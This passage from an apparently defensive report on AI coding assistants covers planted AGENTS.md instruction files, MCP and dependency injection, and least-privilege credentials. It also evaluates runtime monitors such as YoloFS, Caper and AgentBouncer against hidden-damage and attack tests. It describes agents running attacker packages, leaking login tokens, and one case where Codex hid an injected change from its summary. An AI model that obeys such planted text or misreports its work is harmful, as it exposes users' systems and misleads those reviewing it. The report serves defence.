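PromptArmor objected to Anthropic's advice that users should watch for suspicious actions, and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The attack supports that objection, because the user had asked for an analysis of the documents and reading them was part of the job. Sharing a smaller folder would have exposed fewer files, but only the network check could have stopped the upload of a file that the task required.

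The second case began on a real user's computer. On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding assistant from installing a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it was in a file called `AGENTS.md` in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding assistants standing instructions, and this one was written for Codex. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), it looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

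Nobody knows how the `AGENTS.md` file got into the Downloads folder. The researchers suspect a website put it there, because browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems ask before running a downloaded program, but they don't apply this check to text files. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

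In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's file in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders ran the attacker's command too. The researchers mostly used a harmless substitute for the malware. Those settings lie outside the workspace, so Codex's default sandbox should not let a command change them without approval. The rate may therefore be lower for users who keep the sandbox on and read the prompts.

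Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it that led it to send its model traffic through their server in about half of the tests. Help Net Security reports that they obtained the user's login token this way and could take over the account. Their server could also send tool calls to Claude Code, which is the risk Scott Logic described with an untrustworthy model host.

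The researchers don't think either vendor has a bug to fix, because the products are designed to follow such files. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that they advise users not to start an assistant in Downloads, to read any instruction files they didn't write, and to leave approvals and sandboxes on. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) adds that users should replace their login tokens if they find signs of an attack.

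Starting an assistant in Downloads is common enough for this to matter. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers do it at least sometimes, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines. Forever sells protection against such attacks and has published one real case, so these figures measure users' exposure rather than the number of attempted attacks. Anthropic also suggests "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date" as a task for Cowork. Forever tested coding assistants, but this task still gives Cowork access to a folder full of files that nobody has checked.

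Software can plant instruction files as well. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious dependency wrote an `AGENTS.md` file during setup. Codex then added a long delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of a malicious dependency, which can already run code. That is true during the build, but an instruction file can influence later sessions even after the developer removes the dependency. NVIDIA recommends monitoring these files for unexpected changes.

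### A grant for one contract and one log file

Suppose an employee wants Cowork to work out whether a supplier's outages broke the level of service promised in its contract. The contract and the outage log are in a synchronised team folder with several hundred other files.

If the files are small, attaching a copy of each is enough and no folder grant is needed. A log is often too large for that. In that case the employee can make a folder for the task:

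1. Copy both files to a new folder that no service synchronises, and leave the team folder unconnected.
2. Cut the log down to the period in question, and remove any passwords, tokens or customer data.
3. Connect the new folder as read-only, with a second, empty folder for the results.
4. Allow no network hosts, turn off web search, and disconnect email and other services that the task doesn't need.
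5. Ask for the contract clause and the log times behind each finding, and check them against the originals.
6. Move the result to the team folder by hand. Then disconnect both folders, delete the task and delete the copies.

Web search needs its own step because Anthropic doesn't apply the network settings to it. In a third-party deployment, an administrator can enforce the third step with this value for `allowedWorkspaceFolders`:

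```json
[
  {"path": "~/Claude/supplier-review", "mode": "ro"},
  {"path": "~/Claude/results", "mode": "rw"}
]
```

The employee should treat both files as untrusted. The supplier wrote the contract, and a log can contain text that strangers typed into a website. If one of them contains hidden instructions, these limits have the following effects:

| What the instructions ask for | Result |
|---|---|
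| Delete or read other team files | Fails, because the team folder isn't connected |
| Change the copied contract | Fails, because the folder is read-only |
| Upload the log to an outside address | Fails, because the session has no permitted host |
| Leave instructions for a later session | Possible in the results folder |
| Report that the supplier kept its promise | Possible |

The employee can deal with the fourth by opening the results before any assistant uses them again and emptying the folder afterwards. Only checking the clauses and times can catch the last one, because an assistant can give a false answer with only the access its task needs.

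## How can an assistant work on production systems without holding their keys?

A company can keep production keys off the developer's machine and route the assistant's requests through a proxy that checks each one and adds the key. The assistant can then do its work, but neither it nor a malicious script can copy the key. Claude Code on the web reaches GitHub this way. The proxy still carries out any harmful request that its rules allow, so the key should also open few systems and expire soon. Some researchers want to derive these limits from the text of each task. In a test published in September 2026, this method removed most of the unneeded access but left 23 of 100 tasks without a permission they required.

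### Why file limits don't protect production

Limits on file access apply only on the computer where the assistant runs. A production system carries out any request that comes with a credential permitting it. An assistant confined to one project folder can therefore still delete a remote database if one of its commands can use a credential that permits deletion.

That credential may be in an environment variable or in the saved login of a command-line tool, such as Amazon's. An MCP server often holds its own credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server. If the user logs in with an older type of token that covers all their repositories (the projects GitHub stores), the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarising one repository's open issues takes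 only two tools, both read-only.

In 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could exploit a token that grants more access than a task needs. An instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack, whereas restricting the agent's access to files on the laptop would not have.

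### Removing standing access

Most programming tasks don't need access to production systems, so the simplest remedy is to keep production credentials off the developer's computer. The assistant changes the code and tests it against sample data. After a second person approves the change, a deployment service with its own credentials puts it into production. To investigate a fault, the assistant can read a copy of the logs with customer data removed.

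This moves the powerful credential to the deployment service, whose instructions are often in the same repository as the code. If the assistant can change those instructions without review, it may be able to use the service's credentials too, so the approval rule has to cover the instructions as well.

Engineers sometimes need direct access, for instance during an outage. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends a minimal permanent role, with temporary permissions that end when the work does. It also recommends separate approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing permissions. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it expires automatically.

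### A separate identity for the assistant

An assistant that uses the developer's login appears in a production system's records as the developer. After an accident, investigators may know which tool ran but not who authorised it. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, with a written purpose and a named person responsible for it. The company can then suspend the assistant without locking out the developer. The company's logs should record the role, the resource, the action and any user the agent was acting for.

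Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains that the company's GitHub app instead changes code with the user's own token. The assistant can do only what both the app's permissions and the user's permissions allow, so it can't do more than the user could.

Giving an assistant a separate identity limits its access only if someone restricts that identity's permissions. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read role and later asks it to fix the problems it finds. The team then adds more write access than the work needs and never reviews it. Permissions that look harmless individually can also create risks together. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and source code can use them together even though nobody approved the combination.

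An assistant's separate identity protects very little if the assistant can still use the developer's own logins saved on the computer. A sandbox has to hide those logins, or the assistant has to run on a machine that doesn't have them.

### Tokens that expire and open little

A token can limit which resources an assistant can reach, what it can do with them and for how long. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and grants only specified permissions on specified repositories. A token can also limit access to individual records. In an example from Microsoft's developer blog, an MCP server reads a customer number and a region from the token and returns only matching data, so the agent can't get another customer's records even if it requests them.

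Such limits work only if the receiving system checks them. Microsoft advises every system to check them on every call, because a program earlier in the chain may have failed to.

Suppose an assistant has to find out why a query is slow in a staging database, which a company uses to test changes before they reach production. The developer could let it use an administrator key for the company's cloud account, or request a one-hour token that only allows reading that database.

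| | Standing administrator key | One-hour, read-only staging token |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can read | All data in the account, including customers' | The staging database |
| What a thief can change | Delete databases and backups, start servers, create more keys | Nothing |
| What a mistaken assistant can do | Delete production while meaning to clean up staging | Slow the staging database with a heavy query |
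| How long access lasts | Until someone revokes the key, and longer if the thief has created others | Up to one hour |
| What remains afterwards | Copied data, lost data, any new keys | Copied data |

The one-hour expiry mainly protects against stolen credentials being used later, such as keys resold after several days. Malware like that in the Nx attack, which used the stolen token almost at once, can act before the credential expires. During that hour, the protection comes from restricting the credential to read-only access to one database.

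Short-lived tokens also reduce the chance that there is a working token to steal. If the assistant needs the database for three one-hour tasks a week, a working token exists for 3 of the week's 168 hours.

The comparison depends on the staging database containing no real customer data, which isn't true at every company, and on a person or a separate service deciding on each new token. If any program on the laptop can request a token, malware there can keep renewing its access. Some databases check a token only when a connection opens, so a connection opened in the last minute of the token's hour can continue after the token expires.

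### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

Developers can keep even a short-lived token from the assistant. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a setup for a developer's own computer in which the assistant runs in a sandbox that contains a placeholder instead of the key, so a script that searches the sandbox finds only the placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts each request, looks up the matching credential and inserts it before sending the request on. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, makes its proxy the sandbox's only route out.

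The network filter described earlier normally checks only a host's name. A credential proxy has to alter the request, so it can also check what the request would do. In an example from NVIDIA, the proxy lets an assistant read from GitHub but refuses requests that create, change or delete anything there.

Docker offers something similar for SSH keys through an SSH agent, a program that holds keys and signs login requests with them. According to Docker's *Credentials*, programs in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys.

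### The Git proxy of Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs its tools in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, so it isn't a local assistant in this report's sense. Its Git proxy is still a useful case because Anthropic has published detailed rules for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers and never enter the virtual machine. When the assistant uploads a change, the following happens:

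1. Git, running in the virtual machine, sends the change to the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request against its rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token.
4. The proxy sends the request to GitHub, which applies its own permissions.

Anthropic's *Cloud environments* gives the current rules:

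| Request | Proxy's decision |
|---|---|
| Upload changes to a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) | Allow, whichever branch it is |
| Delete a branch | Refuse |
| Upload a tag, a label that often marks a release | Refuse |
| Use GitHub's ordinary programming interface for a repository attached to the session | Allow |
| Use the same interface for any other repository | Refuse |
| Use GraphQL, GitHub's other programming interface | Refuse |

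GraphQL requests are probably refused because they all go to one address and the repository appears only inside the query, which makes them harder to check. As a result, the usual `gh` commands for issues and proposed changes fail, because they rely on GraphQL.

The first rule in the table has changed. In October 2025, Anthropic described the proxy as checking, for example, that a session uploaded only to the branch set for it. The current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches an upload can update, and refers users to GitHub's own branch protection. The change matters most at companies that deploy automatically from their main branch. If GitHub lets the user upload there directly, the assistant can change production without holding a production key.

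Blocking `git push` inside the session may still leave the assistant another way to upload, because it also has built-in GitHub tools, according to Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a developer's account. A branch rule on GitHub covers both routes.

Anthropic offers the same arrangement for other services under the name network secrets. The user stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Sessions can also connect to a listed host even if the network settings would otherwise block it. The key works in every session that uses the environment.

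Users can undo the separation by putting a key inside the boundary. If someone sets a GitHub token as an environment variable, any command in the session can read it. When Claude Code can't fetch a project from GitHub, it uploads the local copy, which may contain credentials. On native Windows, the upload includes uncommitted changes to files such as `.env` if Git already tracks them, while on other systems Claude Code leaves those changes out. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* similarly warns that logging in from inside a Docker sandbox can write credentials there that later end up in saved copies of the sandbox.

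### Misuse without theft

A proxy keeps an attacker from copying the key, but any program in the sandbox can still send requests through the proxy. If the rules allow the assistant to delete records, an injected instruction can make it delete them, and the proxy will supply the key. This is still safer than a copied key because the attacker loses access when the session ends, but a few minutes may be enough to do the damage.

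A request that the rules allow can also set off actions elsewhere that they don't cover. Claude Code on the web can use the user's GitHub account to reply to reviewers' comments on a proposed change. Some companies use software that deploys systems when a comment contains a certain command, and Anthropic warns that a reply from Claude can trigger it. The proxy treats such a reply as an ordinary comment on a permitted repository, so Anthropic suggests turning the feature off where comments can deploy anything.

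The proxy's rules therefore need the same care as a token's limits, and someone still has to decide what each task requires.

### Computing permissions from the task

Companies usually assign permissions by role because nobody has time to change an employee's access for every task. An assistant's task arrives as text, so a program could choose its permissions each time. Noyan (2026) tested this with a three-layer system in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. First, each department has a fixed limit on the permissions its agents can get. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as permission to both read a database and send web requests.

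The test used 600 artificial tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposed access.

| Method | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
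|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Model | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Department limits and model | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The rules against combinations changed none of these results, because the model never granted a combination that they forbid.

The percentages need some care because they include the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The starting point is also unusually generous, as few companies give every agent every permission. But the model also did well against department limits, removing 78.3% of the access they left. On average, the agents kept just under five points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary.

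The larger problem is that some tasks couldn't finish. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for use at a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision (roughly, how often a granted permission was needed) had to reach 0.90. No setting met both conditions. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11 tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42 tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23 for the trained model. A task that lacks a permission either fails or sends a request to the user, which brings back the approval prompts that people read poorly.

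All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment measured exposed permissions, not prevented attacks. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the model may have learned those departments' habits and could do worse at another company.

Noyan concludes that granting permissions for a single task is feasible because a program can read the task description. This holds when the description covers all the work. "Summarise the issues in this repository" nearly does, but "fix the failing build" doesn't, because nobody knows yet what caused the failure.

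A manipulated task causes the opposite error. Noyan's model chooses permissions before the agent opens any files, so an instruction hidden in a file can't widen them later. But people often paste a customer's email or a bug report into the task itself. Noyan acknowledges that if an attacker wrote part of that text, the model will grant more permissions than the real task needs.

The fixed rules don't depend on the task's text, but they are crude. With the model switched off, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair, but the department's limit included both.

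It seems safest to use the task's text only to narrow access within the role's limits, which the text can't change. A wrong prediction of what the task needs can then expose only what the role already allows, and a company can keep production writes out of the role.

### Elastic least privilege

When a task's needs become clear only during the work, the agent's permissions must be able to change. In a design Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a boundary set by its owner. Each added permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. An independent service issues the credentials, so these limits don't depend on the model complying with them.

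The price of holding extra permissions is:

*cost per minute = closeness to a forbidden combination × sum of (power × repetition)*

Read access has a power of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. Repetition starts at 1 and rises when requests come in quick succession. A session may not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. Closeness is 1.5 for a session with one of these and 3 for a session with two, and the service always refuses the third. The service also keeps a record of what the session has read, so returning a permission doesn't reset the count.

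In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository, where it can already read comments from strangers. Reading the code adds 1.5 units a minute to its total. After six minutes it finds the fault and requests write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it returns both permissions, with a total of 93 units. Holding both permissions from the start for 20 minutes would have added 240.

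In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it. The service refuses both attempts to publish because the session already contains untrusted text and private data.

These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible. Nobody has tested whether a real model would respond to the prices. Parkinson and colleagues cite an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time, though those agents had no prices to compare. The rule against combinations would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository.

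The guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can use comes from the issuing service. An old cloud key in a laptop's home folder breaks them, so removing standing access has to come first here too. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm it does in that time. The researchers therefore want any access whose misuse can't be undone to be either approved for each use or forbidden. Deciding such requests while the agent is working is a separate problem.

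### Settings that a project or user can't loosen

Claude Code has managed settings so that a downloaded project can't switch off a company's limits. An administrator installs them on each machine or sends them from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says they override the user's settings, the project's settings and options typed at startup. In a few security-related cases, a stricter value from one of those sources still applies.

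Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* suggests using them for a list of forbidden actions and to stop users from bypassing permission checks. A short version could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.config/gh/**)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The `deny` line blocks access to saved logins for Amazon's cloud and GitHub, and it applies to shell commands if the sandbox is on. The next line removes the mode that skips permission checks. The last line makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects, including a project's own prohibitions, so an administrator has to copy any useful ones into the managed file. Codex has a counterpart called `requirements.toml`, according to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*.

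Project files are a poor place for such limits, partly because developers copy them from one another. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. About 10% were exact duplicates of a file in an unrelated repository, and in three quarters of the matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any permission limits, though Madatha calls that count fragile because the program that searched for limits was unreliable. Madatha also develops a tool for managing these files centrally.

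Managed settings control only the program that reads them. The software vendor eesel AI's guide *Claude Code admin controls* points out that someone with enough control over a computer can run a modified assistant or a different one. The settings also can't narrow a key's permissions. A developer who installs an unapproved assistant on a laptop with an administrator key gives it access to the whole cloud account, whatever the company's Claude Code settings forbid. If the laptop has only a one-hour staging token, the unapproved assistant gets no more access than the approved one would.

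## Can access be decided while the assistant works?

Researchers have built systems that decide access while a command runs. The file system YoloFS holds back an assistant's changes until the user accepts them, and it asks the user about a sensitive path when a program first touches it. In a test with 11 commands that secretly damaged files, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. AgentBouncer sends doubtful system calls to a language model, which allows or refuses each one before it takes effect. It cut the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59% with little effect on ordinary work, but its developers didn't compare it with the kind of sandbox that coding assistants already have.

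### Why a policy set in advance has to guess

An ordinary sandbox gets its rules before a command starts. If the command needs a file that the rules don't cover, the attempt fails at once. Zhong and colleagues point out that the user has to predict such needs, or change the rules afterwards and run the work again. Predicting them is hard with an assistant, which often finds out what a task requires only by doing it.

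Whether to allow access to a file can also depend on the task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a change to the shell's startup file. An assistant needs to make that change to add a folder to the list where the shell looks for programs, but not to update a project's README. An attacker could use the same change to run code whenever a terminal opens. A fixed rule for that file will therefore be wrong for one of the two tasks.

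### How YoloFS holds changes back

After studying reports of file misuse, Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS. One part is a layer in the Linux kernel between the assistant's commands and the real file system. The other is a command-line program for the user and the assistant. The researchers connected YoloFS to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini so that every shell command runs through it. YoloFS is the only file system available to each command, so the programs a command starts can't reach the real files by another route.

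When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the command change the copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS records that the file should appear missing. If it renames one, YoloFS records the new name without copying the contents. Later commands see these changes, but the original files stay as they were.

At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files that the assistant added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The assistant can't accept its own changes.

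YoloFS also records the files' state in a snapshot after each command and shows the assistant what the command changed. If a change is unexpected, the assistant can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them and the assistant can restore them if returning was a mistake.

Git offers some of this for source code, but it tracks only selected files inside a project, and developers often tell it to ignore files such as `.env`. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder that the assistant may be able to delete. According to its *Design and implementation*, YoloFS treats Git's own commands as ordinary file changes, so a user can recover even if the assistant damages the project's history.

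### How YoloFS asks about a path

The user can give any file or folder one of five settings:

- allow everything;
- allow reading, but ask before writing;
- allow reading and refuse writing;
- ask before any access;
- refuse any access.

A file without its own setting inherits the setting of the nearest folder above it. When a command tries to access something that requires the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can decide for that access only or save a rule for later ones, which can cover a whole folder. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

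To answer an approval prompt for a shell command, the user must predict which files the command will touch. YoloFS instead prompts the user when a program tries to open a particular file. Saved answers also differ, since telling Codex not to ask again about `sed -i` lets that command edit other files, while saving a rule in YoloFS lets other commands touch the same file. If a developer permanently allows reading the SSH key so that a project can download components over SSH, a malicious script that runs later in the same project can read the key without a prompt, because the rule applies to the file regardless of which program opens it.

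### The routine build under YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues describe how YoloFS would handle a build in which a malicious dependency reads the developer's SSH key and changes the shell's startup file:

1. The assistant runs the build command without an approval prompt.
2. The dependency's script tries to open the SSH key. YoloFS asks by default before any access to the home folder, so it pauses the script and shows the user the key's path. The user refuses.
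3. The script tries to change the startup file. That file is normally in the home folder too, so the default setting should lead to a second question. Even if the user allows the write, it changes only a copy.
4. After the build, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the assistant the refused read and any changed files.
5. The assistant recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different dependency.
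6. The user reviews the remaining changes and accepts them.

In this report's version of the build, the script also sends data to an outside address. YoloFS controls only files, so it doesn't prevent this. The script no longer has the key, but it can still send out the project's source code unless something else limits the network.

The second step relies on the user's judgement. A question about a private key during a build is easier to understand than a prompt that only names the build command, and it may well lead to better decisions, but nobody has tested this with people. In the researchers' experiments, a program answered the questions. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved clearly dangerous commands, and some might have approved clearly dangerous file access too.

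### Why reading a secret needs a decision beforehand

YoloFS can reverse a file change because the original remains until the user accepts the new version. Reading a file doesn't change it, but puts a copy in the program's memory, which the program can print, save elsewhere or send over the network. Returning to an earlier snapshot doesn't remove any of these copies.

The owner of a stolen key can revoke it, which limits the damage if the thief hasn't used it yet, but a stolen customer list or medical letter can't be revoked. YoloFS therefore lets most changes go ahead and asks permission only for sensitive paths, where someone has to decide before the assistant gets access.

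YoloFS also can't reverse actions outside the computer, such as sending an email or deleting a record from a remote database. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could offer similar protection by showing what an assistant changed, making those changes reversible and asking for approval before any final action. Each service would have to build these features itself.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

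Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects to test whether an assistant would use the ability to undo. In each, they asked for an ordinary task, such as cleaning up temporary files or checking the code's style, but the project's own tool for that task also deleted or overwrote files. They hid the damage at four depths. The table shows what Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did with YoloFS.

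| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Assistant undid it | Left for the user to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script started by a build file | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more such steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart, saw what the program would do and asked the user. Copilot also failed in 10. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, so Codex asked for permission to run them outside it. The researchers counted this as neither a success nor a failure, because Codex's requests showed the commands but not their hidden effects.

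Assistants succeeded under YoloFS by comparing a command's effects with its purpose. After a style check deleted two source files, Claude Code reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the snapshot. The researchers had not told it to look for damage. How deeply a tool's code was hidden made little difference to the results, which makes sense because the list of changed files looks the same either way.

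The three uncorrected cases had effects that seemed to fit the request. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder, then deleted the original, and Claude Code took this for normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two settings files. The assistant could see from the list what had changed, but not whether the user wanted those changes.

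In these cases, the user's final review is the only protection. This is better than an ordinary session, where the files would already be gone, but it works only if somebody reads the list. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so their lists were short. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, accepting the changes meant writing more than 100,000 files, which took YoloFS an extra 3.5 seconds. A person would need days to check them all, and would probably look only at the source files.

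### A separate model that judges the effects

YoloFS first leaves the judgement to the assistant that ran the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published in October, describes Caper, a design that gives the judgement to a second model. Caper runs each command in a container with no network access and holds back its output. It then summarises what the command did, including any files it changed, connections it attempted and protected files it read. The second model compares this summary with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the assistant the output. If it objects, Caper restores the container's earlier state and gives the assistant the reason.

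In one recorded case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read the `.env` file and tried to connect to outside addresses. The model blocked it, although the command itself looked harmless.

Caper shows that reading secrets can be harmless if the data cannot leave the container. The script had already read the secrets, but the network was off, the assistant never received the output, and restoring the container removed any copy. This works less well for builds that download packages. Wu and colleagues argue that Caper could allow access to package registries, because whatever they return stays in the container and disappears with it. But a command can also send data to a registry, and restoring the container does not undo that.

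They also expanded 13 projects from the YoloFS research into 102 tasks with hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including YoloFS. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

YoloFS therefore allowed damage in at least 35.3% of these tasks, compared with 3 uncorrected cases out of 11 (27%) in its own test. The two results aren't far apart, given that Wu and colleagues used a different model as the assistant. YoloFS also relies partly on a person's final review, which an automated test doesn't include. The people who designed both Caper and the 102 tasks also measured Caper's score, and they ran each task once.

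### How AgentBouncer decides before an action takes effect

AgentBouncer doesn't let a command finish before judging it. It uses seccomp, which Linux sandboxes also use to filter system calls, to make the kernel wait for an answer before it opens a file, starts a program, makes a connection or stops a process. AgentBouncer turns each of these system calls into a short request, such as "delete this file", and looks for an answer in this order:

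1. **Earlier decisions.** If the model has already judged the same request during the current task, AgentBouncer reuses the answer.
2. **Fixed rules.** A list of 60 rules allows things that almost every task needs, such as reading shared libraries and starting standard system programs. The list forbids nothing.
3. **Earlier decisions about folders.** When the model allows an access, it can extend the permission to everything in a folder. For instance, it can allow all further writes to a temporary folder that a test run has created.
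4. **The model.** Anything still undecided goes to a language model, which receives the request, the user's task, the current tool call and the assistant's stated reason for it.

The model judges whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, however necessary it seems. It should allow anything clearly safe, even if the need for it is unclear, since an assistant often explores before it has a specific target. Between these extremes, the less necessary an access appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

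AgentBouncer needs the first three steps because even a simple command makes very many system calls. Tasks in the experiment led to an average of 28,167 decisions each, of which only about 8 reached the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the model would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

Network traffic goes through a separate proxy, because a system call reveals only a numeric address. The proxy decrypts each web request so the model can consider the full address and the data the program is trying to send. This check is finer than the usual filter on host names, and could tell a download from GitHub apart from an upload to a stranger's project there.

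If the answer is no, the program receives a permission error, and the rest of the command continues. AgentBouncer then tells the assistant what it blocked. In one test attack, a tool meant to check the assistant's code changes also tried to delete a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, the tool finished its check, and the assistant completed the task.

In the routine build, the script's attempts to read the SSH key and contact an outside server would both go to the model, which has instructions to refuse access to private keys unless the task requires it. The user would not have to answer any questions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, would evaluate only the build command.

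### Who decides, and what can still be undone

YoloFS, Caper and AgentBouncer place the decision at different moments, which affects how costly a wrong decision is.

| | YoloFS | Caper | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The assistant after each command, the user at the end | A separate model | Fixed rules, then a separate model |
| When it decides about a file change | After the command, before the real file changes | After a trial run | Before the change |
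| When it decides about reading a secret | Before the read, by asking the user | After the read, before releasing the output | Before the read |
| What it can undo | File changes, until the user accepts them | Everything in the container, until the model approves | Nothing that it has allowed |
| Network connections | Not covered | Blocked during the trial run | Checked one request at a time |

If AgentBouncer's model wrongly allows a deletion, the file is gone, whereas under YoloFS the user can still reject a deletion that the assistant wrongly accepted. But YoloFS needs a person for every decision that can't wait, while AgentBouncer can run unattended overnight. A company could combine the two approaches, using a model to guard secrets and the network and a file system to hold back changes. None of the three papers tests such a combination.

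### The test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 85 attack goals, such as stealing a file or opening a way into the computer from outside. They paired each with a real programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of faults reported in public projects. They then delivered every attack by four routes, which gives 340 attacks:

- text in the task description that presents a harmful command as a required setup step;
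- a tool that does what it promises and also runs the attack;
- a harmful script already on the computer, with text in the task that tells the assistant to run it;
- code in the project that attacks when the assistant runs the tests.

The assistant was mini-swe-agent, a simple research program that works through shell commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both its model and AgentBouncer's judge.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the assistant unsupervised and with five other defences. AgentSpec checks tool calls against handwritten rules. LlamaGuard-Tool uses a safety model from Meta to classify each tool call before it runs. AgentSentinel monitors a program's actions and has a model judge them, but it can stop the program only after an action has happened. The table leaves out two defences that stopped fewer than one in five attacks.

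| | Unsupervised | AgentSpec | LlamaGuard-Tool | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command in the task | 97.65% | 5.88% | 0.00% | 16.47% | 12.94% |
| Malicious tool | 100.00% | 89.41% | 12.94% | 50.59% | 7.06% |
| Script on the computer | 100.00% | 0.00% | 15.29% | 25.88% | 15.29% |
| Code in the project | 100.00% | 20.00% | 17.65% | 42.35% | 7.06% |
| **All attacks that succeeded** | **99.41%** | **28.82%** | **11.47%** | **33.82%** | **10.59%** |
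| **Tasks solved without an attack** | **71.47%** | **63.53%** | **1.18%** | **76.47%** | **72.94%** |

LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it did so by refusing 71.57% of harmless tool calls. The assistant solved only one of the 85 tasks and often didn't get far enough to trigger the attack.

AgentSpec did well when the harmful command appeared in the tool call, but badly against malicious tools, whose calls look normal. It stopped every attack that used a planted script because one of its rules blocked any command that starts Python, but that rule also blocked much of the real work. AgentSpec would normally ask the user in some of these cases, but the researchers replaced the questions with refusals so the test could run unattended. A user might have allowed more of the work.

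In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the program only after the attack had taken full effect, which shows why the timing of the access decision matters.

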